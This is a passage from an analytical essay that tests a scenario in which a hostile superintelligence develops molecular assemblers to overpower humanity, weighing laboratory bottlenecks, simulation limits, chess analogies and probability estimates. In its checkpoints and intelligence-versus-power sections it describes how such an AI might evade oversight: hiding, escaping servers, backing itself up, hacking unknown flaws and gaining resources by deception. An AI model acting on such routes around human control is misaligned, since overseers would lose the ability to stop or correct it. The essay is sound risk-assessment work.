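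Someone on the other side guessed that 10,000 immortal geniuses with a billion years, a generous computing budget and practically no experiments of their own would have perhaps a 40% chance of success. The founder put the chance at zero. Neither guess is based on a calculation, but they show how much informed people disagree about E even when they can assume as much intelligence as they like.

The AI could take a middle course between one attempt and a long series of experiments by sending a laboratory thousands of variants at once, chosen so that the results would distinguish between its theories. It could then learn in three rounds what human chemists learn in thirty, so intelligence would reduce E without eliminating it. Defenders also point out that a good design can tolerate some ignorance. A tap works even though nobody can predict the turbulent flow inside the pipe in detail. Their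 critic agreed, but thought that finding such designs also takes experiments, as it did for the inventors of the transistor.

### How far simulation can replace experiments

An AI could try to replace laboratory experiments with calculation. The Schrödinger equation governs electrons in molecules, so in principle an AI could use it to calculate the outcome of every reaction. But the calculation is enormous, because a full solution has to cover every combination of positions the electrons could occupy. One sodium and one chlorine atom, the smallest repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. With only ten possible values for each of an electron's three coordinates, there are 10^84 combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

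Chemists therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the combinations with a single map of how densely the electrons fill each point in space. In its simpler forms, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, known as GW, grows with the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute for the simple method and 100 minutes for the accurate one with 100 electrons (illustrative figures). Larger systems then take this long:

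| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

If all 70 million atoms in Freitas's smallest self-copying assembler were carbon, with four outer electrons each, the simple method would need about 40 trillion years to do a single calculation for it.

An assembler's designer could simulate a tool tip or a bearing in detail and then treat it as a finished component, as chip designers do with transistors, so nobody would need to simulate the whole machine at once. Neural networks trained on DFT results already simulate much larger structures than DFT can, with far less computation, and a superintelligence would presumably find better shortcuts. The limits on DFT and GW apply only to those methods, so they do not prove that no practical method exists.

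Accuracy is a bigger worry than size, because the trained networks reproduce the errors of the calculations they learn from. Simple DFT is often wrong by a factor of two on the band gap, which largely determines how well a material conducts electricity. A careful version of GW published in 2006 was still about 8% off for diamond. Mechanosynthesis depends on a different property, but small errors can matter there too. The two bonds that competed in CBN's experiments differed by only about 1% in calculated strength, and the team learned by trying the tool that it worked, contrary to what the difference suggested.

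The company founder also pointed out that common versions of DFT leave out the weak attraction between neighbouring surfaces, which matters a lot in a machine with parts that slide past each other. Chemists have corrections for this, but they check them against measurements, and few measurements exist for machinery that nobody has made. An AI could avoid part of the difficulty by using only molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict, but it is unclear whether enough of them exist to build an assembler.

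Simulation also limits s, because a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one still has to wait for a supercomputer to finish. Any part of C that consists of calculation shrinks only as fast as the AI can get more computers or better algorithms.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommends asking the same question about extra intelligence. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days, since intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust",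 and the idea that it would add very little.

Amodei lists what would hold such an AI back. Cells, animals and machinery run at their own speed, and some experiments have to follow others. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever theorists cannot choose between their theories without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Legal rules and people's habits slow things down, and the laws of physics cannot be changed. He expects an AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a cell experiment that replaces an animal one.

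He is optimistic about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make these discoveries, and that the discoveries often come years later than they could have, rarely need large budgets, and mostly do not depend on each other.

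The same tests give mixed results for mechanosynthesis. Merkle and Freitas published a germanium tool more than twenty years before CBN reported placing carbon with one, which suggests that a shortage of people and money caused the delay. This supports a shorter estimate for an AI. But the cheap attempt stalled and the expensive one succeeded, so equipment mattered too. The remaining steps also depend heavily on each other, since nobody can test an arm before building its parts. Amodei's tenfold speedup for biology may therefore be too high for assemblers.

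In the online discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objected that Amodei assumes AIs only a little smarter than the best humans, though progress might not stop there. Another argued that nanotechnology would speed up experiments, and that humanlike robots could already speed them up at least tenfold. The robots are a reasonable way to raise p, but nanotechnology can't help here because the AI doesn't have it until the project is over.

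### What AI achieved in 2026

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can work when E is practically zero. The fluid-flow proof that Genewein and colleagues mention is OpenAI's solution to a famous problem, published in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen, so the 88 hours may not include all the thinking behind the proof. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* quotes a start-up whose system proved an open conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of its run.

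In both cases a computer could check every step of the proof, so the AI found out whether it was right without waiting for anything in the physical world. These results support a very large s but are not evidence about p.

In a chemistry project the following month, Google and the company Molecule.one asked an AI system to find a new reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* (2026) reports that the system had an idea and a plan within three days. It later took half an hour to work out the conditions for 384 experiments, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI brings "alien science" closer* (2026, in Ukrainian). Chemists adjusted the plan and robots carried it out in a real laboratory.

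Nearly all the experiments failed because they combined two ingredients that turned out to be incompatible, which neither the AI nor the chemists had foreseen. One experiment that left out one of these ingredients worked, and the team based a second round on it, in which 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, six of seven succeeded. The project had begun on 2 October, and by 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked with a broad range of starting materials.

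The AI took about three of the 30 days to produce its initial idea and plan the experiments. If it had done both instantly, the project would still have taken about 27 days, unless the AI had also replaced the chemists who checked its work. Running 384 experiments at once did not make the project 384 times faster, because all but one shared the same mistake and so taught the team much the same thing. The exception was valuable because it differed from the rest. To achieve a high p, an AI needs to vary its experiments as well as run many of them.

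The three rounds were completed within the 20 days after the plan was ready, so each took about a week. Some automated laboratories are much faster. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When the laboratory chooses its next experiment* (2026, in Arabic) describes PoLARIS, a system that makes light-emitting nanomaterials in tiny droplets, measures their brightness and uses the result to adjust the next recipe. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. At that speed, a hundred rounds would take ten hours instead of almost two years.

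Elsewhere, testing lags behind generating hypotheses. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids, and then tested hypotheses about five of those amino acids. People still did some of the handling. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that operate around the clock with human help, as its title suggests. Working 168 hours a week instead of 40 would by itself make p about four, if the machines never broke down.

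None of these laboratories does anything like diamond mechanosynthesis. PoLARIS can mix a droplet and shine a light on it in minutes, whereas CBN works in a very cold vacuum and takes a picture after every push. To raise p for mechanosynthesis, an AI would need many more microscopes, and the time needed to build them would count towards E.

### Comparing published estimates

The longest estimate comes from the computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), he guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever arrived. He considered AI separately, and expected it to speed up parts of the work within the next decade or so, assuming no explosion in its abilities. People would still have to order supplies, prepare samples and work out why experiments failed. An AI could avoid relying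 on people by building a huge automated laboratory, but that would be a major project in itself, and he thought people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping it. He told readers to take his guess about much more advanced AI, and everyone else's, "with a double grain of salt".

One reader complained that the post hardly addressed superintelligence, and another thought that simulations lasting days or weeks would not be a problem for a patient AI. Both have a point. The 60-year figure is also for a field in which few people were working. In some of those years, nobody has the money to think about the problem or run experiments, and an AI that wanted an assembler would skip them.

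The year or two in Cotra's nanotechnology prediction starts when AIs far better than human experts are already at work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes an earlier stage, expecting AIs to beat the top experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. She thinks those AIs might then need a year or two to control enough robots to run chip factories and gather raw materials. If both periods started at the same moment, nanotechnology would have to arrive at about the same time as the robots that would do the experiments.

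In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, AIs first direct human workers, then run robot factories, and only then reach nanotechnology. Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year. Nanobots might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, but Forethought bases this on biological analogies and past trends in manufacturing costs, from which we can't tell when the first nanobot would appear.

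Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024) cites a prediction market in which users expected an assembler about a year after superintelligence. They trade with play money on a question that nobody can settle soon, so their forecast is little more than an average of guesses. In another market on the same site, users put the chance that the first assembler would be built using proteins at 51%, and gave no other route more than 13%.

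| Estimate | Time | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| titotal | 60 years or more | 2023, at that year's pace of research |
| Freitas | 16 years | About 2007, with roughly $900 million |
| Cotra | A year or two | When superhuman AIs start work |
| Prediction market | About a year | The arrival of superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky | About a week | When an AI that thinks a million times faster starts work |

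These estimates are less contradictory than they look, because they start from different points and assume different workers. The formula can show how large p must be to get from one to another. Suppose half of Freitas's 16 years would have been laboratory work (an invented share). Ignoring the time spent thinking, those eight years shrink to one or two if p is between four and eight, which a laboratory that works day and night nearly achieves. If titotal's 60 years include 30 years of laboratory work (also invented), the AI needs a p of 15 to 30 to finish in the same one or two years.

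Finishing in a week would require a p of about 420 with Freitas's eight years, or more than 1,500 with titotal's thirty. At three days per delivery, only two rounds would fit in that week, however many laboratories the AI used. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore plausible only if E is close to zero, whereas Cotra's could be right even if a superintelligence had to do as many experiments as people would.

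In the interview, Cotra gave a reason such disagreements last. People who expect slow change have seen many inventions take longer than promised, and they assume that some bottleneck will always turn up. People who expect fast change have looked at particular bottlenecks and found that each one lowers the maximum speed of progress, but not to today's speed. The two sides can make progress if sceptics about assemblers list the experiments that must be done in sequence and how long each takes, and believers identify which ones an AI could skip.

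## Set limits on what the AI is assumed to do

Someone defending a superintelligence scenario, when asked which experiments the AI could skip, may answer that nobody can say, because working it out would take a mind as good as the AI's. This answer has some merit, but it can be used to defend any scenario, since the AI might know a way around whatever obstacle a critic raises. An assessor therefore has to decide how much a scenario may assume on the grounds that the AI is smarter than people.

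### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to defend this kind of answer in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another online supplement to their book. To predict the moves of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, you would have to play as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. They expect that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

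Chess ratings make it possible to estimate a player's odds of winning without predicting any moves. Under the Elo system, each 400-point difference in rating multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal estimated his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549. The 2,449-point gap makes the odds against him 10^(2,449/400), or about 1.3 million to one.

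In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a much stronger mind deserves deference even though it can make mistakes. When Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, makes a move that looks bad to an amateur, the amateur should look for what he has missed. Yudkowsky and Soares call Carlsen efficient relative to the amateur, meaning that Carlsen may make mistakes but the amateur cannot predict them. Similarly, if very advanced aliens estimated the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, their figure would be off, but we could not tell whether it was too high or too low.

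This rules out some bad reasoning about AI, such as relying on a safety plan that works only if the AI never thinks of copying itself to another computer. But being stronger does not make a player efficient in every position. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess position in which White has extra pieces that can't do anything useful. A human sees at once that the game is a draw, while Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White.

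There is a similar historical argument for leaving the AI's abilities open. A scientist in 1850 could not have named most of the inventions of the next hundred years. Radio, X-ray machines, nuclear reactors and transistors all depended on physics that nobody knew yet. But the scientist could have correctly predicted that no later machine would produce more energy than it received, because physicists had worked out the conservation of energy in the 1840s.

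Other confident claims about limits soon proved wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn what the stars are made of, but in 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun from its light. Comte was thinking of the methods he knew, whereas the conservation of energy applies to every method. When a sceptic says that an AI could never do something, the assessor should ask whether the limit applies to every method or only to known ones.

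### Games with missing pieces

However capable a mind is, it can fail to win if the position doesn't allow it. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play always secures at least a draw. The forecast that Stockfish will win at chess depends on both its rating and the two sides starting with the same pieces.

titotal tested this by removing some of Stockfish's pieces. Without its queen, the program lost about nine games in ten to him. Without a rook it did far better, and he needed about fifty games to win one. He concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome, and that a rogue AI might face a very large one if people caught it early.

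Stockfish was a weak test, though, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to play from a losing position. Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have adapted Leela, another strong program, to play with missing pieces. In November 2025, one adapted version played 31 long games without a rook, mostly against masters and strong club players in Israel, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025). The same version beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 9.5 to 4.5 in a match of three-minute games (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

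People can badly misjudge where such a limit lies. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero, another superhuman program, would play at a rating of only about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should reliably crush it. By December 2025, a player needed a rating of roughly 2,400, close to International Master strength, to break even in fast games against a version of Leela without a queen. That is about 900 points above the estimate, though the speed of the games accounts for part of the difference.

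There is still a limit to the handicap a stronger player can overcome. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 games from 2026 in which Leela played masters and grandmasters, giving up its queen in exchange for the opponent's knight, with just over three minutes a side. Only one opponent finished with a winning score, 20 to 14. Extra time helps the human players a lot. With a rook missing, Leela performed about 600 rating points worse in 90-minute games than in three-minute ones.

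If the same holds outside chess, it matters a great deal whether a scenario gives people minutes or years to respond. In the assembler scenario they get no time, because the machines strike without warning. That claim depends on chemistry, so results from chess cannot support it.

### Where the comparison with chess fails

A chess program can learn what works by playing millions of games against itself because the rules of chess are fixed and known. An AI trying to build a molecular assembler would not know all the rules, since nobody has measured how most of the necessary reactions behave. It would have to learn them through laboratory experiments, many of which would fail, and could go only as fast as the equipment allowed.

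Everyone also knows that a chess player is trying to win. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an AI will achieve whatever it aims for, but this implies disaster only if its aim conflicts with human survival, and the assessor needs a separate argument that it does.

Some of the differences between chess and real conflict favour the AI. titotal points out that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, none of which exists in chess. An AI could also hide that there was a contest at all, which a chess player cannot do.

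If nobody can predict a superintelligence's moves, as the chess argument holds, then nobody can predict that it will build molecular assemblers. The argument supports at most the forecast that the AI would win somehow. Anyone who forecasts that it would win suddenly, by using assemblers, is predicting its moves and needs evidence about them.

### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence. The table shows an everyday example of each limit and how much that limit matters to the assembler scenario.

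| Limit | Example | Does it matter here? |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Concrete takes days to harden, however clever the builder is | Yes, for every experiment the AI cannot simulate |
| Physical manipulation | Somebody has to dig up the copper before anyone can make wire | Yes, until the AI has machines of its own |
| Incomplete observation | Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next year | Yes, for untested reactions and for how people will respond |
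| Complexity | The number of possible delivery routes explodes as stops are added | Sometimes, but a good approximation is often enough |
| Computability | No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop | Hardly ever, because a designer can use programs that certainly stop |
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light | Rarely, because present technology is far from most of these limits |

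Physical limits can leave a lot of room for improvement, as the energy used in computing shows. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A modern AI chip uses a few hundred million times as much for a single arithmetic operation.

Signal delays would seem longer to a faster mind. A signal needs at least 0.067 seconds to travel around the Earth to the opposite side. The AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, which thinks a million times faster than a person, would experience this as more than 18 hours. It would have to run distant operations with long waits between messages, as empires once did by letter, but its human opponents would still be far slower.

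Incomplete observation is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days (an invented rate). Making the starting measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only ten doublings, or 20 days. To forecast a year ahead with the same accuracy, the AI would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. It could instead adjust its plan as events unfolded, but a plan to kill everyone at the same moment leaves little room for adjustment if people respond unexpectedly.

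Scholars disagree about whether complexity sets a hard limit on what an AI can do. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that it does, because the possible outcomes of any realistic decision multiply too quickly for any physical computer to evaluate them all. He thinks this defeats the usual argument that AIs with very different goals would all seek power. But chess programs cannot evaluate every possible game either, and they win by concentrating on the promising lines. Genewein and colleagues note that limits of this kind often describe only the worst case. For example, a round trip with 70 stops has about 10⁹⁸ possible orders, yet ordinary software can find the shortest.

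Some complexity limits are also only conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain search problems grows exponentially with their size. An assessor should rely less on such a limit than on the conservation of energy.

Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing. The limits are more useful for working out what each step would require. For the assembler scenario, that is mostly laboratory time and measurements that nobody has made.

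### How much intelligence to assume

The assessor still needs a definite assumption about what the AI can do. Genewein and colleagues suggest one to make their definition of superintelligence concrete. In it, a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it finishes at least ten times faster.

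Even 10,000 experts would put in 100,000 years of work. If all 58 people who signed CBN's paper on removing silicon atoms had worked on it full time for the seven years since the company's grant, they would have put in about 400. The assumption gives the AI at least 250 times as much expert effort as CBN has spent, which is generous. It does not give the AI a laboratory, and the tenfold speed-up may not hold where progress depends on how fast experiments can be run. The assessor can write the assumption into the scenario, add a list of equipment, and treat anything beyond that as a separate claim needing its own support.

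An intelligence explosion is a process in which AIs design better AIs, which design better ones still. Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people sometimes assume this process would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. He thinks it might stop well short of that because of limits in the chips, the algorithms or the training data. He adds that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments and could still lose a game that favored its opponent.

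Ord also shows how a rising curve can mislead. Suppose researchers measure an AI by the average number of tasks it completes between failures. An AI that fails one task in a hundred scores 100, and one that fails one in a million scores a million. An AI that never fails has an infinite score, but it is only perfectly reliable at that kind of task and might be unable to do anything else.

### Intelligence and power

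Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to the concept of superintelligence because they think it confuses capability, which is roughly how well a system can perform tasks, with power, which is its ability to change the world. They argue that human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence. For example, people today can cross an ocean in a few hours, which was impossible for people ten thousand years ago who had much the same brains.

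In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can control a very capable AI by controlling what it has access to. Their methods include monitoring, circuit breakers and giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. The claim that an AI could design a molecular assembler is therefore separate from the claim that it could get one built, because even a perfect design can't be built without a laboratory.

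Critics have two good replies. The first is that people may hand over power voluntarily. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan himself foresees chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that happened, an AI would not need to steal permissions. The second is that people invented their tools, so intelligence did turn into power, though it took thousands of years. The disagreement is then about how quickly an AI could do the same, which for assemblers depends mostly on laboratory work.

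According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor regard "superintelligent" AI as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". An assessor doesn't have to reject the concept. The comparison with tens of thousands of experts is clear enough to reason with, and the distinction between capability and power is useful even if the concept is incoherent.

### Signs that a scenario has become fiction

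Every scenario about unbuilt technology contains guesses, but it becomes fiction only when nothing constrains them.

It is a bad sign if no finding would lower anyone's confidence in the scenario. When titotal suggested that people might catch a rogue AI early, a reader replied that no superintelligence would let people discover the fight until it was certain to win, and that an AI found on a laboratory's servers had probably already escaped. On this view, the scenario fits any search result, because an AI we don't find is hiding and one we do find has been found too late. The reader could repair the argument by saying what traces an escaped AI would leave, so that failing to find them would count against the scenario.

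Most disagreements about AI risk are open to evidence in this way. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on a popular podcast said about AI. About two-thirds of the underlying disagreements between optimists and pessimists about human extinction were over forecasts or what causes what, and only 11% were over values. People can check a forecast as events unfold if someone has said in advance what would count against it.

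Another bad sign is that every obstacle gets the answer "it would find a way". titotal remarked that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm at 800 kilometres an hour. One reader replied that the AI might have worked out how to scramble missile guidance systems using only the laboratory's infrastructure, but did not say how. Another reader's suggestion, that the AI might launch missiles itself before people had time to think, was better because it names a specific means, and a government can check whether any AI has access to its missiles.

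A scenario is also unrealistic if it puts no limits on the AI's time, energy or data. Ord discusses a simple model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning. AIs do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, computers in this model become infinitely fast after four years.

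The thirtieth doubling in this model takes 2/2²⁹ years, or about 0.12 seconds. In that time somebody would have to design, manufacture and install chips that run twice as fast as the previous ones. Ord treats the model as an illustration and expects each round of improvement to have some minimum duration, which would end this kind of growth. To apply the same check to a scenario, the assessor writes beside each step which resources it uses up and where the AI gets them.

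The last sign is that the defenders do nothing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that a superintelligence could raise money by analysing economic data and trading at high speed. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harder than it sounds because anyone who trades on a piece of knowledge moves the price, which uses up the profit. Many of the AI's rivals would also have AIs. The superintelligence might still make a lot of money, but the scenario has to allow for what the other traders would do.

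The opposite mistake is to assume that the defenders always keep up. Koçak and colleagues analyse the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages as a spam filter does. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a threat to human existence allows no second chance. This objection is strong because LeCun's pattern comes from harms that people survived and learned from.

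### Testing an answer to the checkpoints argument

Swoboda and colleagues mention trading while replying to a popular argument against worrying about superintelligence, that people would pass several checkpoints at which they could stop a dangerous AI. People could decide not to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off.

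Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after the AI exists because they think these underestimate its capabilities. A superintelligence would plan and persuade far better than people do, so they think it is "likely to find ways to acquire resources without human assistance". They also name particular methods, so an assessor can check these one by one instead of relying on a general claim that could answer any obstacle.

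Some of the methods Swoboda and colleagues describe hold up well. They say a superintelligence could break into computer systems by exploiting unknown flaws, and evidence for this has grown since they wrote. Genewein and colleagues report that an AI system has found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Swoboda and colleagues also say the AI could back itself up. Copying software is easy, though each copy would need powerful computers to run on.

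The claim about resources is weaker. Trading, persuasion and hacking could bring the AI money and cooperation, but it would still depend on people, for example to make chips, whether it paid for their help or got it by deception. None of these methods would let it run a power grid or a chip factory without people, so the checkpoint about automating the economy remains largely unanswered.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Swoboda and colleagues consider the argument that AI endangers humanity only through human failings. They object that if its defenders can call every counterexample another human failing, the argument becomes trivially true and uninformative. They could apply the same standard to themselves, because the claim that a superintelligence would pass every checkpoint is also trivially true if the word's definition includes that ability.

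The claims they were answering were no better supported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had simply asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Anyone who claims the checkpoints will protect us has to show that they work, so describing plausible ways past them is a reasonable reply. A risk analysis needs more, because a plausible way past a checkpoint could have a probability of 2% or 90%.

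Their treatment of the earliest checkpoint, the decision not to build a superintelligence at all, is much stronger. They argue that people might not recognise a dangerous system in time, because AI models have shown abilities that were hard to predict. They also doubt that companies would cooperate, since no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. The argument would be visibly weaker if developers learned to predict new abilities reliably, or if the leading companies agreed on a pause and kept to it.

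## Put a probability on the scenario

Estimating each step of a scenario separately can help an assessor tell a 2% chance from a 90% one. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends splitting a complex scenario into steps, turning each into a specific question, and writing down the evidence and assumptions behind each answer. It borrows techniques from industries with a longer history of assessing risk.

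The assessor then multiplies. If a scenario needs five things to happen and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The scenario has a two-in-three chance of failing, even though every step looks likely. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

### From the earlier checks to a number

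For the assembler scenario, the substitution test determines which steps belong in the product, and the other checks supply their probabilities. The table uses only invented numbers. It assumes that a hostile superintelligence already exists and estimates the probability that it uses assemblers to win suddenly within two years.

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does physics allow a machine that can defeat people and replace their industry? | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
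| Can the AI develop it within two years? | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Does the AI finish before people notice and stop it? | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Do the machines work as planned once released? | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All four | 0.0004 | 0.036 | 0.42 |

The middle estimate is 3.6%, but the highest is about a thousand times the lowest. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because an assessor who is too pessimistic about one step may be too optimistic about another. The range would be about right if a single mistake, such as misjudging how good the AI is at physical work, affected all four rows.

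The 3.6% also covers only part of the danger from a hostile superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the probability of a permanent disaster into the part that passes through a specified catastrophe and the part that does not, and allows an analyst to leave out the second part only by explicitly assuming it is zero. The risk from an AI that waits for people to build automated factories belongs in the second part.

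*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts two routes into one formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ and p₄ the chances of two ways a takeover could end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two routes contribute 0.12 and 0.056, for a total of about 0.18. The factor (1 − p₃) keeps the formula from counting a world twice when both routes would have led to disaster. Anyone using the formula also has to choose a time horizon, because the chance of a takeover by 2030 differs from the chance by 2100.

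### One commenter's credences

In 2023 a commenter responded to titotal's doubts about nanotechnology by giving separate probabilities for separate claims. The commenter wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could develop it within a few years. They gave an 80% probability that a general-purpose factory that could copy itself was possible using diamond-like material, and 95% if it could use any material. They guessed there was a 50% chance that such a factory would appear, but only about 5% that it would be diamond-like.

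The commenter's numbers imply a 53% chance (0.50 / 0.95) that the AIs build a factory of any material if it is possible, but only about a 6% chance (0.05 / 0.80) for a diamond-like one. So the commenter thought a diamond-like factory was probably physically possible, but expected some other material to be good enough and much easier to reach.

titotal's credence that the diamond-like factory was possible was somewhere between 0 and 10%, because a single unworkable step would be enough to rule it out. But titotal was more than 95% confident that some self-copying thing more impressive than bacteria was possible in some material. Apart from diamond, then, the two mostly disagreed about what the AIs could do in the time available.

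The commenter admitted to having made up the 50%, but suggested a better method, which was to spread one's belief over how much more research the job would take. As an illustration, they gave the first tenfold increase over all past research a 5% chance of being enough, and each further tenfold increase 5% of whatever probability remained. The chance that n tenfold increases are enough is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

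and it takes 14 of them to pass 50%. Suppose the AIs could do ten million times as much thinking about assemblers as people have done, but only a hundred times as many experiments (both invented). If thinking is the bottleneck, n is 7 and the chance is 30%. If experiments are the bottleneck, n is 2 and the chance is 10%.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

The commenter's credence in a diamond-like factory had to be lower than their credence in a factory of any material, because the first is a special case of the second. People often get this backwards, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described as the conjunction fallacy. They told people about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist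 movement. According to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman ran a version with scenarios, which is closer to what a risk assessor does. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. They asked another group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and the average was 0.47%. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine. No forecaster saw both versions, so none could notice the contradiction. Readers of an AI scenario are in the same position because they usually see only the detailed story.

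Researchers disagree about how serious the error is. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* questions whether people who give the usual answer about Linda are making a mistake, since they know so little about her. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that modest payments made the error significantly less common, and that letting people discuss the question in groups of two or three greatly reduced it. But payment made little difference in a dice game that Tversky and Kahneman designed. Of the students who played for $25, 65% chose a bet that could not be better than another on offer, about the same share as among students who only imagined playing.

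How often people make the error depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes earlier studies in which 70% of people made the error when they rated likelihoods from 0 to 100, but only 22% did when they estimated how many out of 100 people fitted each description. In the paper's own experiments, thinking aloud reduced the error in judgements about people but not in judgements about drawing poker chips.

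Before showing anyone the assembler story, an assessor might ask a small group to imagine 100 hostile superintelligences and estimate how many would win by any means, and then how many would win with assemblers. The second number can't be larger than the first, which includes wins with assemblers.

### Splitting a claim until it looks impossible

Someone who distrusts detailed stories can make the opposite mistake and give them too low a probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 0.016, so Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump went on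 to win.

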